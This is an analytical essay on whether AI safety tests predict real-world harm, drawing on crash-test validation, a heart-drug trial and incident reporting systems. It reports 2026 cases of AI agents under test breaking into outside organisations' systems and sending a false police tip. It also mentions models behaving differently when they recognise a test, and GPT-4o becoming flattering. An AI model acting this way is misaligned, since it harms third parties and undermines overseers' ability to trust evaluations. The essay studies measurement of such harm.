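Some of the best evidence on how reliably incidents are detected comes from tests in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

If victims had been the only source of reports, the public would have learned of at most one case. Three cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice an intrusion. Even if the third organisation noticed, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the cases show that an intrusion can go unrecorded even when the victim is an organisation with its own staff and computer logs.

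Anthropic's review is unusual because the total number of runs is known. It found three cases in 141,000 runs, or about two per 100,000. But a model can reach an outside organisation only from a machine with a live internet connection. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that the machines in these cases were online because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner. If only a tenth of the runs had a live connection, the rate among those runs would be about 20 per 100,000. Neither rate applies to customers' use of the released models.

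Hugging Face noticed the attack before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's models. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. In the two Anthropic cases that the victims missed, the only evidence anyone recognised was in the developer's logs. A database that relied only on victims or only on developers would have missed important information.

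Cases can also take months to come to light:

- Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, TechRadar reports. The police had the tip all that time, but presumably didn't know that a model had written it.
- OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. For about a month of that time, according to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI already knew.
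- Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, by TechRadar's count. Fischer and Presta put the company's delay in telling the public at nearly two months, and say it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Evidence can be lost during such delays. Organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article, so Australian officials might have had only six days to save theirs.

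Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. A co-founder of Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against such incidents, thinks the true number is over 80, based on his own tally. Part of the gap may also come from different ways of counting, since Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one case or as 20.

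These were tests, in which developers control the environment and can search complete logs. After release, an agent may work inside a customer's systems, where the developer can see what the agent tried to do but only the customer can see what happened as a result. Developers will probably miss a larger share of the harm there than they did in their own tests.

### Why monitoring is hard

NIST had studied the wider problem of monitoring deployed AI before most of these incidents came to light. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) describes what people who monitor AI find difficult. It draws on three online workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. It also draws on a review of 87 papers. The researchers started with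 23 and found the rest by following citations and participants' suggestions until June 2025.

Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions. The result is a broad survey of expert opinion. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or how much harm goes unseen, and it predates the agent incidents of 2026.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The examples here apply them to a health chatbot:

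| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still recognise a heart attack after an update? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Does it answer promptly at night? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do patients understand its advice? |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can someone extract another patient's details? |
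| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards | Does it meet the rules for medical devices? |
| Large-scale impacts | Features of the system with wide effects | Does it give some groups worse advice? |

The last category excludes harm across society because the report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. Rao and colleagues leave out societal indicators, economic trends and measures of how widely people have adopted AI. The report therefore wouldn't cover a rise in deaths from untreated heart attacks or a count of how many people use chatbots for medical advice, although calculating a rate of harm requires data on both harm and use.

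Many of the barriers they found would also hinder attempts to measure harm. Cost, privacy, trade secrets, weak incentives to report, and the difficulty of tracking models whose weights are public also hinder government data collection. Monitors lack agreed standards, and each incident database has its own criteria. Even a company willing to share data may have promised business customers not to share their logs. Organisations also struggle to hire people who can do the monitoring.

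Other barriers would remain even if every company cooperated. Often there is no reliable record of the correct answer to check a model's output against. Companies may not know whether a user is a child or a doctor. Employees use AI through personal accounts that their employers can't see. Feedback forms attract mainly unhappy users, so they can't show how common a problem is.

Workshop participants also worried that monitors concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. One said that current efforts focus on incidents, whose records depend heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how an incident system could capture a harm that affects thousands of people but no individual can observe. For example, a hiring program might slightly lower the scores of older applicants, a pattern that would appear only in data on all the applicants.

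### Which harms the records can count

Harms are easiest to count reliably when they leave evidence that somebody routinely checks and that points to AI. Invented citations in court filings and crashes of self-driving cars meet both conditions fairly well. Unauthorised actions by agents under test can too, but only if the developer searches all its logs and publishes the result along with the number of runs.

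Records of scams and fake sexual images can give a minimum count of cases, because victims often discover what happened and some go to the police or the press. Others stay silent out of shame, or never realise that the voice on the phone was artificial. The recording or image also rarely shows which model produced it, so even a complete count would be hard to compare with any one model's test results.

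Officials record nearly all deaths, including those from suicides and violent attacks, but death certificates don't record chatbot use. It becomes known only if relatives or investigators find the conversations, and these may not show whether the person would have acted differently without the chatbot. Existing records can therefore help identify cases that deserve investigation, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of deaths caused by chatbots.

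The records contain the least information about harms that people don't recognise, such as slightly worse medical decisions, unfair rejections by employers or a gradual dependence on a chatbot. These may be among the most common harms, but nobody can tell from an incident database whether they are. The records also contain no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

Even when records are incomplete, a single well-documented case can show that a test missed something. Comparing two models requires much more evidence, because the models may differ in how much people use them and in how likely their harms are to be found and recorded.

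## How car safety and medicine checked their tests against outcomes

Differences in how cars are used also distort comparisons between them, even though the United States has kept a national register of fatal crashes since 1975. The US government found a way to account for these differences and showed that its crash tests predict who dies. A case from medicine is less reassuring, because a measurement predicted death well only until doctors started treating patients to improve it.

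### Crash-test scores and deaths on the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour since 1979, under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). Instruments in belted dummies measure the forces on the head, chest and thighs. More than a decade after the tests began, Congress told the agency to find out whether the results predicted real injuries and deaths. Kahane (1994) gives the fullest account of the answer in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*.

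Comparing test scores with each car's death rate doesn't work, because the death rate also depends on who drives the car and how. Among cars built in 1985 to 1987, the Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, and most of that difference comes from the drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, had tried to adjust such rates for the size of the car and the driver's age and sex. But drivers of the same age and sex still drive differently from one model to another. After the adjustment, the Chevrolet Nova had a risk index of 95 and the Toyota Corolla one of 70, though they were essentially the same car.

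Kahane therefore looked only at head-on collisions between two cars. Reckless driving may cause such a collision, but both drivers are then in the same crash, and their driving records no longer matter much. Who survives depends mainly on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs, and the drivers' ages and sexes. To isolate protection, Kahane used formulas to adjust for weight, age and sex. The adjustment can be large. In fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, the formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among the women as among the men.

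Both drivers also had to be wearing seat belts, as the dummies were. Earlier researchers had made little progress, partly because too few Americans wore belts. By 1993, after many states had passed seat-belt laws, the register held 396 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars closely matched a model that NHTSA had tested.

In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g (56 times the force of gravity) on the dummy's chest and the other had recorded 56 g or less:

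| Chest reading in the test | Deaths expected from weight, age and sex | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 g or less | 77.6 | 74 | 0.95 |
| More than 56 g | 68.2 | 80 | 1.17 |

Drivers of the cars with better readings had a 19% lower risk of death (0.95 / 1.17 = 0.81). When cars were compared on a score that combined the head, chest and thigh measurements, drivers of the cars with better scores had a 26% lower risk in 117 collisions.

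These two figures probably make the tests look slightly better than they are, because Kahane chose the 56 g boundary and the weights in the combined score to work best on these same collisions. But other boundaries and an unweighted total gave similar results. His overall estimate is a reduction of 15% to 25%.

The result holds for groups of cars, but Kahane warns that a particular model with a poor score may be no more dangerous than average. The data also showed no significant difference between cars with exceptionally good scores and those with average ones, so the test was better at identifying bad cars than at choosing among good ones. The test also predicts only what happens once two cars have collided, so a sports car could score well and still kill more people than a family car because its owners crash more often.

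Scores and survival also improved together. The share of cars with a poor combined score fell from 49% in model years 1979 to 1982 to 9% in 1987 to 1991, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24%. Kahane doesn't claim that the testing program caused this, since a new rule on automatic occupant protection was another likely reason.

### What the deaths in good cars revealed

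A test can become uninformative because it has succeeded. In IIHS's moderate overlap crash test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, drivers of cars rated good in this test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. Eventually nearly every new car was rated good, so the ratings barely distinguished between new cars, even though people were still dying in them.

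IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that researchers examined frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars, and about a quarter were small overlap crashes. In these, only the front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree, and the impact often misses the frame rail that would absorb much of the energy. In 2012 IIHS added a test in which 25% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. At first about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% poor. By 2023 almost all were rated good.

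IIHS then checked the new test against driver deaths too. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes and adjusted for the vehicle's type and weight and the driver's age and sex. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor, and drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely. The 5% difference for vehicles rated marginal was not statistically significant.

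The 12% is much smaller than the older test's 46%, but the two figures cover different crashes. Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every kind of frontal crash. IIHS thinks the benefit is probably much larger in the crashes the test imitates. A valid test can look weak if the outcome data include many events it wasn't designed to predict.

Outcome data can also show which parts of a test to keep. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that drivers of vehicles rated good in the institute's original side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. But side impacts still accounted for 23% of occupant deaths in 2020. Researchers examined serious side crashes in good-rated vehicles and found that many were more violent than the test. IIHS concluded that the test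 measured the right things but was too mild, and that expensive new dummies were unnecessary. It replaced the 3,300-pound barrier moving at 31 miles per hour with a 4,200-pound one moving at 37, according to its *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test*. The new barrier carries about 80% more energy.

### A measurement that improved while patients died

Drug trials that wait for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often use a substitute measure, or surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that surrogate endpoints can be badly misleading.

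After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Their trial tested the assumption that suppressing the beats would help patients survive. The researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and selected those whose extra beats were suppressed, meaning the treatment had worked by the substitute measure. They then randomly assigned these patients to receive the drug or a placebo.

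Of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, 63 died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and repeat heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so monitoring only those would not have revealed the danger.

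The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but it could not show what would happen when a drug removed the beats. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 1,000 untreated patients have many extra beats and half have few. Within a year, 8% of those with many and 3% of those with few die, which makes 55 deaths. A drug then reduces everyone to a few extra beats. The number of deaths could be any of these:

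| Role of the extra beats and the drug | Deaths among 1,000 treated patients |
|---|---|
| The beats cause the additional deaths, and the drug does nothing else | 30 |
| The beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, and the drug does nothing else | 55 |
| The beats are only a sign, and the drug itself kills another 50 people | 105 |

All three are compatible with the same correlation in untreated patients. In general,

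effect on deaths = effect through the measure + effect by every other route

A substitute measure is trustworthy if changing it changes the outcome and the treatment has little effect on the outcome by other routes. Researchers can't establish either condition just by observing patients. They need randomised trials that record both the measure and the outcome, preferably for several treatments. Each trial shows a treatment's effect on the measure and its effect on deaths. If, across many trials, treatments that improve the measure more also save more lives, the measure can stand in for deaths in tests of similar treatments. A treatment that works differently needs new evidence, because it may have different side effects. Even with three drugs that suppressed the same abnormal heartbeats, researchers did not assume that all would do the same harm. They continued the trial with the third, moricizine,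 according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

Crash tests have a similar weakness. The load on the dummy's thighs predicted drivers' deaths, though leg injuries alone seldom kill. Kahane did not fully understand why, but he noted that well-designed cars tend to do well on all the measurements. A manufacturer that only added padding at knee height might therefore improve its cars' thigh scores without preventing any deaths.

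### Reports that reveal a problem but not its rate

Trials are too small to reveal every side effect, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected harm after approval. It keeps drug reports in a database called FAERS and medical device reports in one called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, and patients can report voluntarily.

Analysts search these reports for combinations of a drug and a medical problem that come up unusually often. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of the 200,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so liver failure appears six times as often in reports about the new drug. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that 3% of patients suffer liver failure or that the drug makes it six times as likely. The database doesn't show how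 many people took the drug or how many cases nobody reported. A news story may have prompted some of the reports. The share would also be high if the drug caused few other problems.

Such signals can still change how doctors use a product. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccination could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. This led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Vaccines are an unusually favourable case because health authorities also count the doses given, so they can at least calculate the number of reports per dose.

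Reports have also influenced testing before approval. According to Weidinger and colleagues, reports in MAUDE showed that some devices failed in ways that depended on patients' race, and these findings informed government guidance on including a suitable range of people in device trials. Writing that guidance required knowing that trials had not adequately represented some patients, but not how often the devices failed. A count of reports can't show whether trials that followed the guidance predicted failures better.

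### Crash reports without mileage

Software that drives cars is closer to today's AI systems, and the US has required reports of its crashes since 2021. NHTSA's Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Companies named in the order must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must also report automated-driving crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many that only damaged property. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the order will produce about 3,700 reports of driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 of automated-driving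 crashes a year.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for exposure, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The counts also depend on how each company learns of a crash. Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may hear nothing unless the owner contacts them. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called after a month, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

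By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Tesla also had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data than its competitors. It reported eight times as many fatal crashes as the other companies combined, but the reports alone can't show whether its customers also drove eight times as many miles with the system on. If they did, and all companies detected fatal crashes equally well, Tesla's rate per mile would match the others' combined rate.

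Crash records for automated cars are also hard to compare with those for human drivers. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that when its researchers tried to do this for fully automated cars, they had to discard 25% of the records because the event was not a crash, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were milder than those people usually report to the police, which left about one record in six. IIHS asked the agency to require each company to report its monthly mileage by location.

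In May 2026, NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and said that requiring mileage would change its focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can still request mileage when it investigates a particular case. This reasoning is sound for a system meant to detect defects, and the reports have prompted numerous investigations. But without mileage, five years of mandatory reporting have not produced the data needed to tell whose system is safest.

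Pooling data from different car manufacturers to measure safety is technically feasible. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organisation, combined mileage records from several manufacturers in a partnership between government and industry. The manufacturers collected mileage in different ways, some during dealer visits, yet the estimates of how well driver assistance works agreed with earlier studies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also planning a rule on testing automated driving that would identify metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes", according to the Office of Management and Budget.

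### How far the comparison with AI holds

Stein et al. and Weidinger et al. both look to medicine and transport for ways to monitor AI. One difficulty is that AI models are replaced faster than cars. Kahane had cars from 13 model years and could match a test to later cars with the same design. IIHS published its check of the small overlap test 11 years after introducing it. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment covered four successive ChatGPT models in about seven months. At that pace, a rare harm may not happen often enough to measure before the next model arrives.

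Kahane combined data from many car models to check whether cars with better scores protected drivers better on average, so he did not need to validate each car's score. Researchers could do the same with AI models if the models had all taken the same test. This is harder when questions leak into training data or every new model gets full marks, because testers then have to replace the test before many models have taken it.

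AI also has far more uses than a car has ways of crashing. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately design generative AI for open-ended use, which makes it hard to define what to measure. Narrowing the question helps, as when Kahane studied whether belted drivers survive head-on collisions rather than whether cars are safe in general. Researchers could similarly study whether people who ask a chatbot about chest pain reach a hospital in time, though a good result would provide little evidence about the same chatbot's legal advice. The outcome data would also have to identify who had asked the chatbot. Including people who hadn't would dilute the effect, as happened when Teoh and Monfort had to include every frontal crash.

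The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. Criminals look for requests that a model fails to refuse and share what they find, whereas the objects a car hits don't adapt to its weak points. A refusal test that predicted misuse well in spring could predict it poorly by autumn, even if neither the test nor the model had changed, so researchers would have to keep checking the test against new data. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, while steel bends the same way in a laboratory as on the road.

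Kahane says that manufacturers were designing their vehicles for the 35-mile-per-hour crash test. That seems to have done no harm, since deaths fell as scores improved. The test resembles a real collision closely enough that a structure that protects the dummy usually protects the driver. An AI developer can't assume that training a model to score better on a safety test will also make it less harmful. Models with high scores may have done less harm in the past because careful developers made them, and raising another model's score would not make its developer careful. Thumbs-up ratings from users are normally a sign of good answers, but training GPT-4o to get more of them helped make its answers flattering. The lesson of the heart trial therefore applies especially to AI. Each new method of raising a score needs its own check against outcomes, even if the score predicted harm well before.

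The largest difference between cars and AI is that car crashes are better recorded. A fatal crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, and the cars involved are easy to identify. No register lists the people whom a chatbot has harmed. These harms are most like crashes with driver assistance, where the police may record the death without anyone knowing that the software was on. But AI companies that run their own models can measure how much those models are used more easily than many car manufacturers can measure driving, because every conversation passes through their servers. If governments set up incident reporting for AI without also asking for total use, they won't be able to calculate rates of harm, which is the problem NHTSA has with driver-assistance crashes.

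The heart trial did not need a national register because the researchers knew which patients had received which treatment and followed them for months. They needed only about 1,500 people because death was fairly common in this group and the drugs more than doubled the risk. Similar trials could measure the more common harms from AI without waiting for a register, but no trial of practical size could detect a harm that affects one user in ten million.

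## What a study linking test results to harm would need

For harms too rare to study in a trial, researchers would have to combine a developer's test results and usage figures with records that hospitals, police forces and others keep. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a developer's test of medical advice predicts how often people having a heart attack delay treatment because of what a chatbot told them. The study would need seven steps:

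1. The agency defines the harm and a scale of severity.
2. Before releasing a new model, the developer uses its test results to forecast the rate of harm, and gives the forecast to the agency so that nobody can change it later.
3. After release, the developer counts how many people asked each version of the model about such symptoms.
4. Hospitals record whether a heart attack patient had consulted a chatbot and, if so, which version.
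5. Doctors with no ties to the developer decide whether the advice delayed treatment.
6. The agency scores the forecast by a rule it chose in advance.
7. If the forecast was poor, the developer must revise the test and use the new version to forecast harm from its next model.

OpenAI's deployment simulation covers part of this loop. The company registered forecasts of what the model would write and scored them against real use, but it did not forecast what would happen to users.

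### A forecast that nobody can change

The idea of grading forecasts about AI models predates that work. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan proposed a way for a regulator to check how well a developer understands its own test results. The regulator would build a wider set of tests of the same kind, describe them to the developer, and ask it to predict, without running them, whether the model would pass each one. If the developer's yes-or-no predictions were right little more than half the time, it probably wouldn't know how the model would behave in the real world either. The regulator could then demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

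Chan's forecasts are about further tests, which a developer could predict well while knowing nothing about patients. In the agency's study, developers would forecast outcomes instead. Chan's approach requires stopping developers from secretly running the tests first, and he suggests limiting their time, their computing power or what they know about the tests. Next year's heart attacks haven't happened yet, so a developer forecasting them could use everything it knows. It could still influence the count after release, for example by making harm harder to report, which is one reason to have outsiders collect and judge the outcomes.

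A good forecast also has to beat an easy one. Chan suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Another easy forecast is that nothing will change from the previous model. OpenAI's simulation did not beat that forecast overall.

Underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan warns that this would encourage developers to exaggerate. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind each forecast and looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate. A simpler solution is to penalise both kinds of error equally and apply the caution when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

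Chan is unsure whether his proposal is worth the effort, because a developer in doubt could just run more tests, and grading each developer would have little point if all of them predicted results equally badly. The first objection is weaker when the forecast is about harm, because more tests of the same kind can't show whether any of them predict harm. It would also be important to know if everyone forecast harm badly, because developers and regulators rely on these tests when deciding what to release.

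The forecast should specify how the developer ran the test, including the question format. Safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding* depended on the format, so a developer that chose it after seeing the outcomes could pick the one whose scores best matched them. The forecast should also fix the period it covers. Williams and colleagues counted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, but a study counting heart attacks would need a longer period.

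### Defining the harm and identifying the model

The study should define harm precisely enough that two doctors judging the same case would reach the same answer. A workable definition might cover people with a confirmed heart attack who asked the chatbot about their symptoms in the previous 24 hours, followed its advice to wait, and reached hospital at least two hours later as a result. A definition such as "bad outcomes after medical advice" is too vague.

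The study also needs a severity scale, because a two-hour delay should not count as much as a death. Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing scales from established fields such as trauma medicine. For their study of teenagers in distress, they took four levels from a clinical assessment tool, and experts helped convert these into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose model X causes 100 harms with a weight of 0.1 and five with a weight of 1, while model Y causes 20 harms at the lower weight and 12 at the higher. X scores 15 and Y scores 14, so Y looks slightly safer. If the lower weight were 0.05, X would score 10 and Y 13, and the order would reverse. The agency should therefore set the weights before seeing any outcomes, and publish the number of harms at each level so that readers can try other weights.

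A product name alone doesn't identify a model. Yu and colleagues advise people who run benchmarks to record the access date, system prompt, settings and a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the weights do). Incident records need the same information, but a hospital doctor has no time to collect it. The developer could display a version code in every conversation for the patient or a relative to copy. If nobody copied it, the hospital could note the product and the time, and the developer could look up the version.

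The developer's usage figures have to use the same codes and count only the relevant users. A study of heart attacks needs the number of people who described possible symptoms of one to the chatbot, not the total number of users.

### Judging the outcomes and scoring the forecast

The doctors who judge each case should see the medical record and the conversation, but not the model's name or test results. Doctors who knew that a model had done badly in testing might blame it more readily, which would make the test look accurate. Language models could help sort the conversations, but they could not replace the doctors. Yu and colleagues used one to grade chatbots' replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items.

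For rare harms, the agency could use this scoring rule, which is almost equivalent to the one OpenAI used:

score = λ − *K* log λ

*K* is the number of harms that the doctors confirm. λ is the number expected under the forecast, which is the forecast rate multiplied by exposure and by the share of harms that the study detects. Lower scores are better. Suppose people have 230 million conversations with a model and the study detects every harm. A forecast of one harm per 10 million conversations gives a λ of 23, and a forecast of two per 10 million gives a λ of 46. If the doctors confirm 40 harms, the lower forecast scores −102.4 and the higher one scores −107.1, so the higher forecast scores better. If they confirm 30, the scores are −71.1 and −68.9, so the lower forecast scores better.

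Under this rule, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if any harm occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half an event to each count and one to the number of trials. A test with no failures in 100,000 replies then gives a forecast of about five per million replies.

The agency and the developer also need to agree in advance on what counts as a poor forecast and what the developer must do after one. For example, if a test does worse than a forecast of no change on two releases in a row, the developer might have to revise the test or stop citing it as evidence about that harm. Without such a rule, a developer could explain away every poor forecast. A revised test has to forecast the next model's outcomes, because anyone can adjust a test to fit outcomes they have already seen.

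### Who holds the data today

No single organisation has everything the study needs:

| What the study needs | Who has it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Developers, and government institutes for their own tests | Full publication, and forecasts of harm based on the results |
| Use of each version | Developers, and companies that host models | Figures by type of conversation, and any count for open models on private computers |
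| Version involved in a harm | Developers' logs | A place for it in hospital and police records |
| What happened to the person | Hospitals, police, employers and families | A lawful link to the conversation |
| A judgement about the cause | Courts, in a few cases | Independent assessors who review cases routinely |
| A score for the forecast | OpenAI, for forecasts of behaviour | Anyone scoring forecasts of harm |

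Access to government test results has worsened. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented an executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An agency with legal access could still use the results, but outside researchers could not check its conclusions.

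### When the safer model looks worse

Even with all these data, the study could reach the wrong conclusion if people report harms from one model more often than harms from another. In this invented example, model A causes twice as much harm as model B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 million | 500 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 500 |
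| Share of harms reported | 5% | 20% |
| Reported harms | 50 | 100 |

B is the safer model, but it has twice as many reports. Its developer may have an easy reporting form, or its users may have relatives who notice when something goes wrong.

The general relationship is

ratio of reported rates = ratio of true rates × ratio of shares reported

Here that is 2 × (5% ÷ 20%) = 0.5. The models' order reverses whenever the share reported for B is more than twice the share for A. Collecting more data doesn't help, because with ten times as many conversations, A would have 500 reports and B 1,000, and the ratio would still be 2.

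One remedy is to look for harms in a way that doesn't depend on the model. For example, a sample of hospitals could ask every heart attack patient about chatbots, whether or not anyone had complained. Another is to estimate the share reported by comparing two separate sources. Suppose auditors search a random sample of each model's conversations, follow up with the users, and find 80 harms from A and 40 from B. Four of the 80 and eight of the 40 are also among the reports. If the two sources are independent, then

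total harms ≈ reported harms × harms the auditors found ÷ harms in both

This gives 50 × 80 ÷ 4 = 1,000 for A and 100 × 40 ÷ 8 = 500 for B, which are the true figures. But the estimates are fragile when the overlap is small. One more match would reduce the estimate for A to 800. The method will also underestimate the total if severe cases are more likely to appear in both sources.

### How many harms a comparison needs

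Suppose two models have equal use, everyone reports harms from both equally well, and one model causes twice as many. It should then account for two-thirds of all the harms instead of half. The question is how many harms researchers must observe to tell two-thirds from half. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. The number of harms is then

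*n* = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)]² ÷ (⅔ − ½)² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the models cause one and two harms per 10 million conversations, then 10 million conversations with each produce three harms on average. Reaching 68 therefore takes about 230 million conversations per model. The requirement depends heavily on the size of the difference:

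| Harm from the worse model ÷ harm from the better one | Harms needed in total | Conversations per model if all harms are recorded | Conversations per model if a tenth are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 947 | 4.3 billion | 43 billion |
| 1.5 | 194 | 780 million | 7.8 billion |
| 2 | 68 | 230 million | 2.3 billion |
| 3 | 29 | 72 million | 720 million |

The better model causes one harm per 10 million conversations in every row.

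For the most popular chatbots, it is much harder to find and confirm harms than to get enough conversations to study. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and if each had only one conversation a week, they would reach 230 million conversations in two days. A smaller competitor might replace its model before people had used it enough.

### Models that nobody releases

When a developer acts on its test results, it removes some of the cases that would show whether the tests were right. In May 2026, Anthropic was giving its Mythos model only to a controlled group of companies (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). Those companies' experience can't show how much damage criminals would have done with public access. If a developer withholds a model because of a false alarm, the outcome data won't reveal the mistake.

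No statistical method can recover these missing outcomes. A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages and measuring harm at each stage. Researchers can also track harm from a similar model released by another company, though that company's safeguards and customers may differ. At the least, they should list predictions about withheld models as untested and not count them as successes.

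Withholding the worst models also makes the test look less useful among the rest. A university that admits only applicants with high marks may find that marks barely predict who does well there, because its students' marks are all alike. The test might still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard correction for it bears the name of the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

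*R* = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between test scores and harm among released models, *u* is the spread of scores among all models divided by the spread among released ones, and *R* is the estimated correlation for all models. If *r* is 0.30 and *u* is 2, then *R* is 0.60 ÷ √1.27, or about 0.53.

The correction assumes that developers chose which models to release by their scores on this test, that harm rises linearly with the score, and that the spread of harm around that line is the same at every score. Nobody can check the last two assumptions for models that were too dangerous to release. Researchers would also need the scores of unreleased models, which developers have little reason to publish.

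### Too few models

The correction also does not reduce uncertainty, which is large because few models exist. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.78. After correction, the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.93. A study would need about 85 models to detect a true correlation of 0.30 with 80% power, and about 26 to detect one of 0.53.

Researchers can get more comparisons by studying several harms and every update to a model. For example, Williams and colleagues made 27 comparisons between models for disallowed content, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20. But the comparisons covered nine kinds of content in each of three launches, so anything unusual about one launch could affect nine results. If results from the same launch had a correlation of 0.3, the 27 comparisons would provide about as much information as eight independent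 ones. Pooling data from several developers would help more, if they had all run the same tests on their models.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Safeguards added after a test can also make an accurate test look wrong. Suppose a test correctly predicts that model P would cause eight harms per million conversations and model Q would cause two. The developer responds by adding safeguards to P that prevent 80% of the harm. P then causes 1.6 harms per million conversations and Q still causes two, so the test appears to have ranked them in the wrong order.

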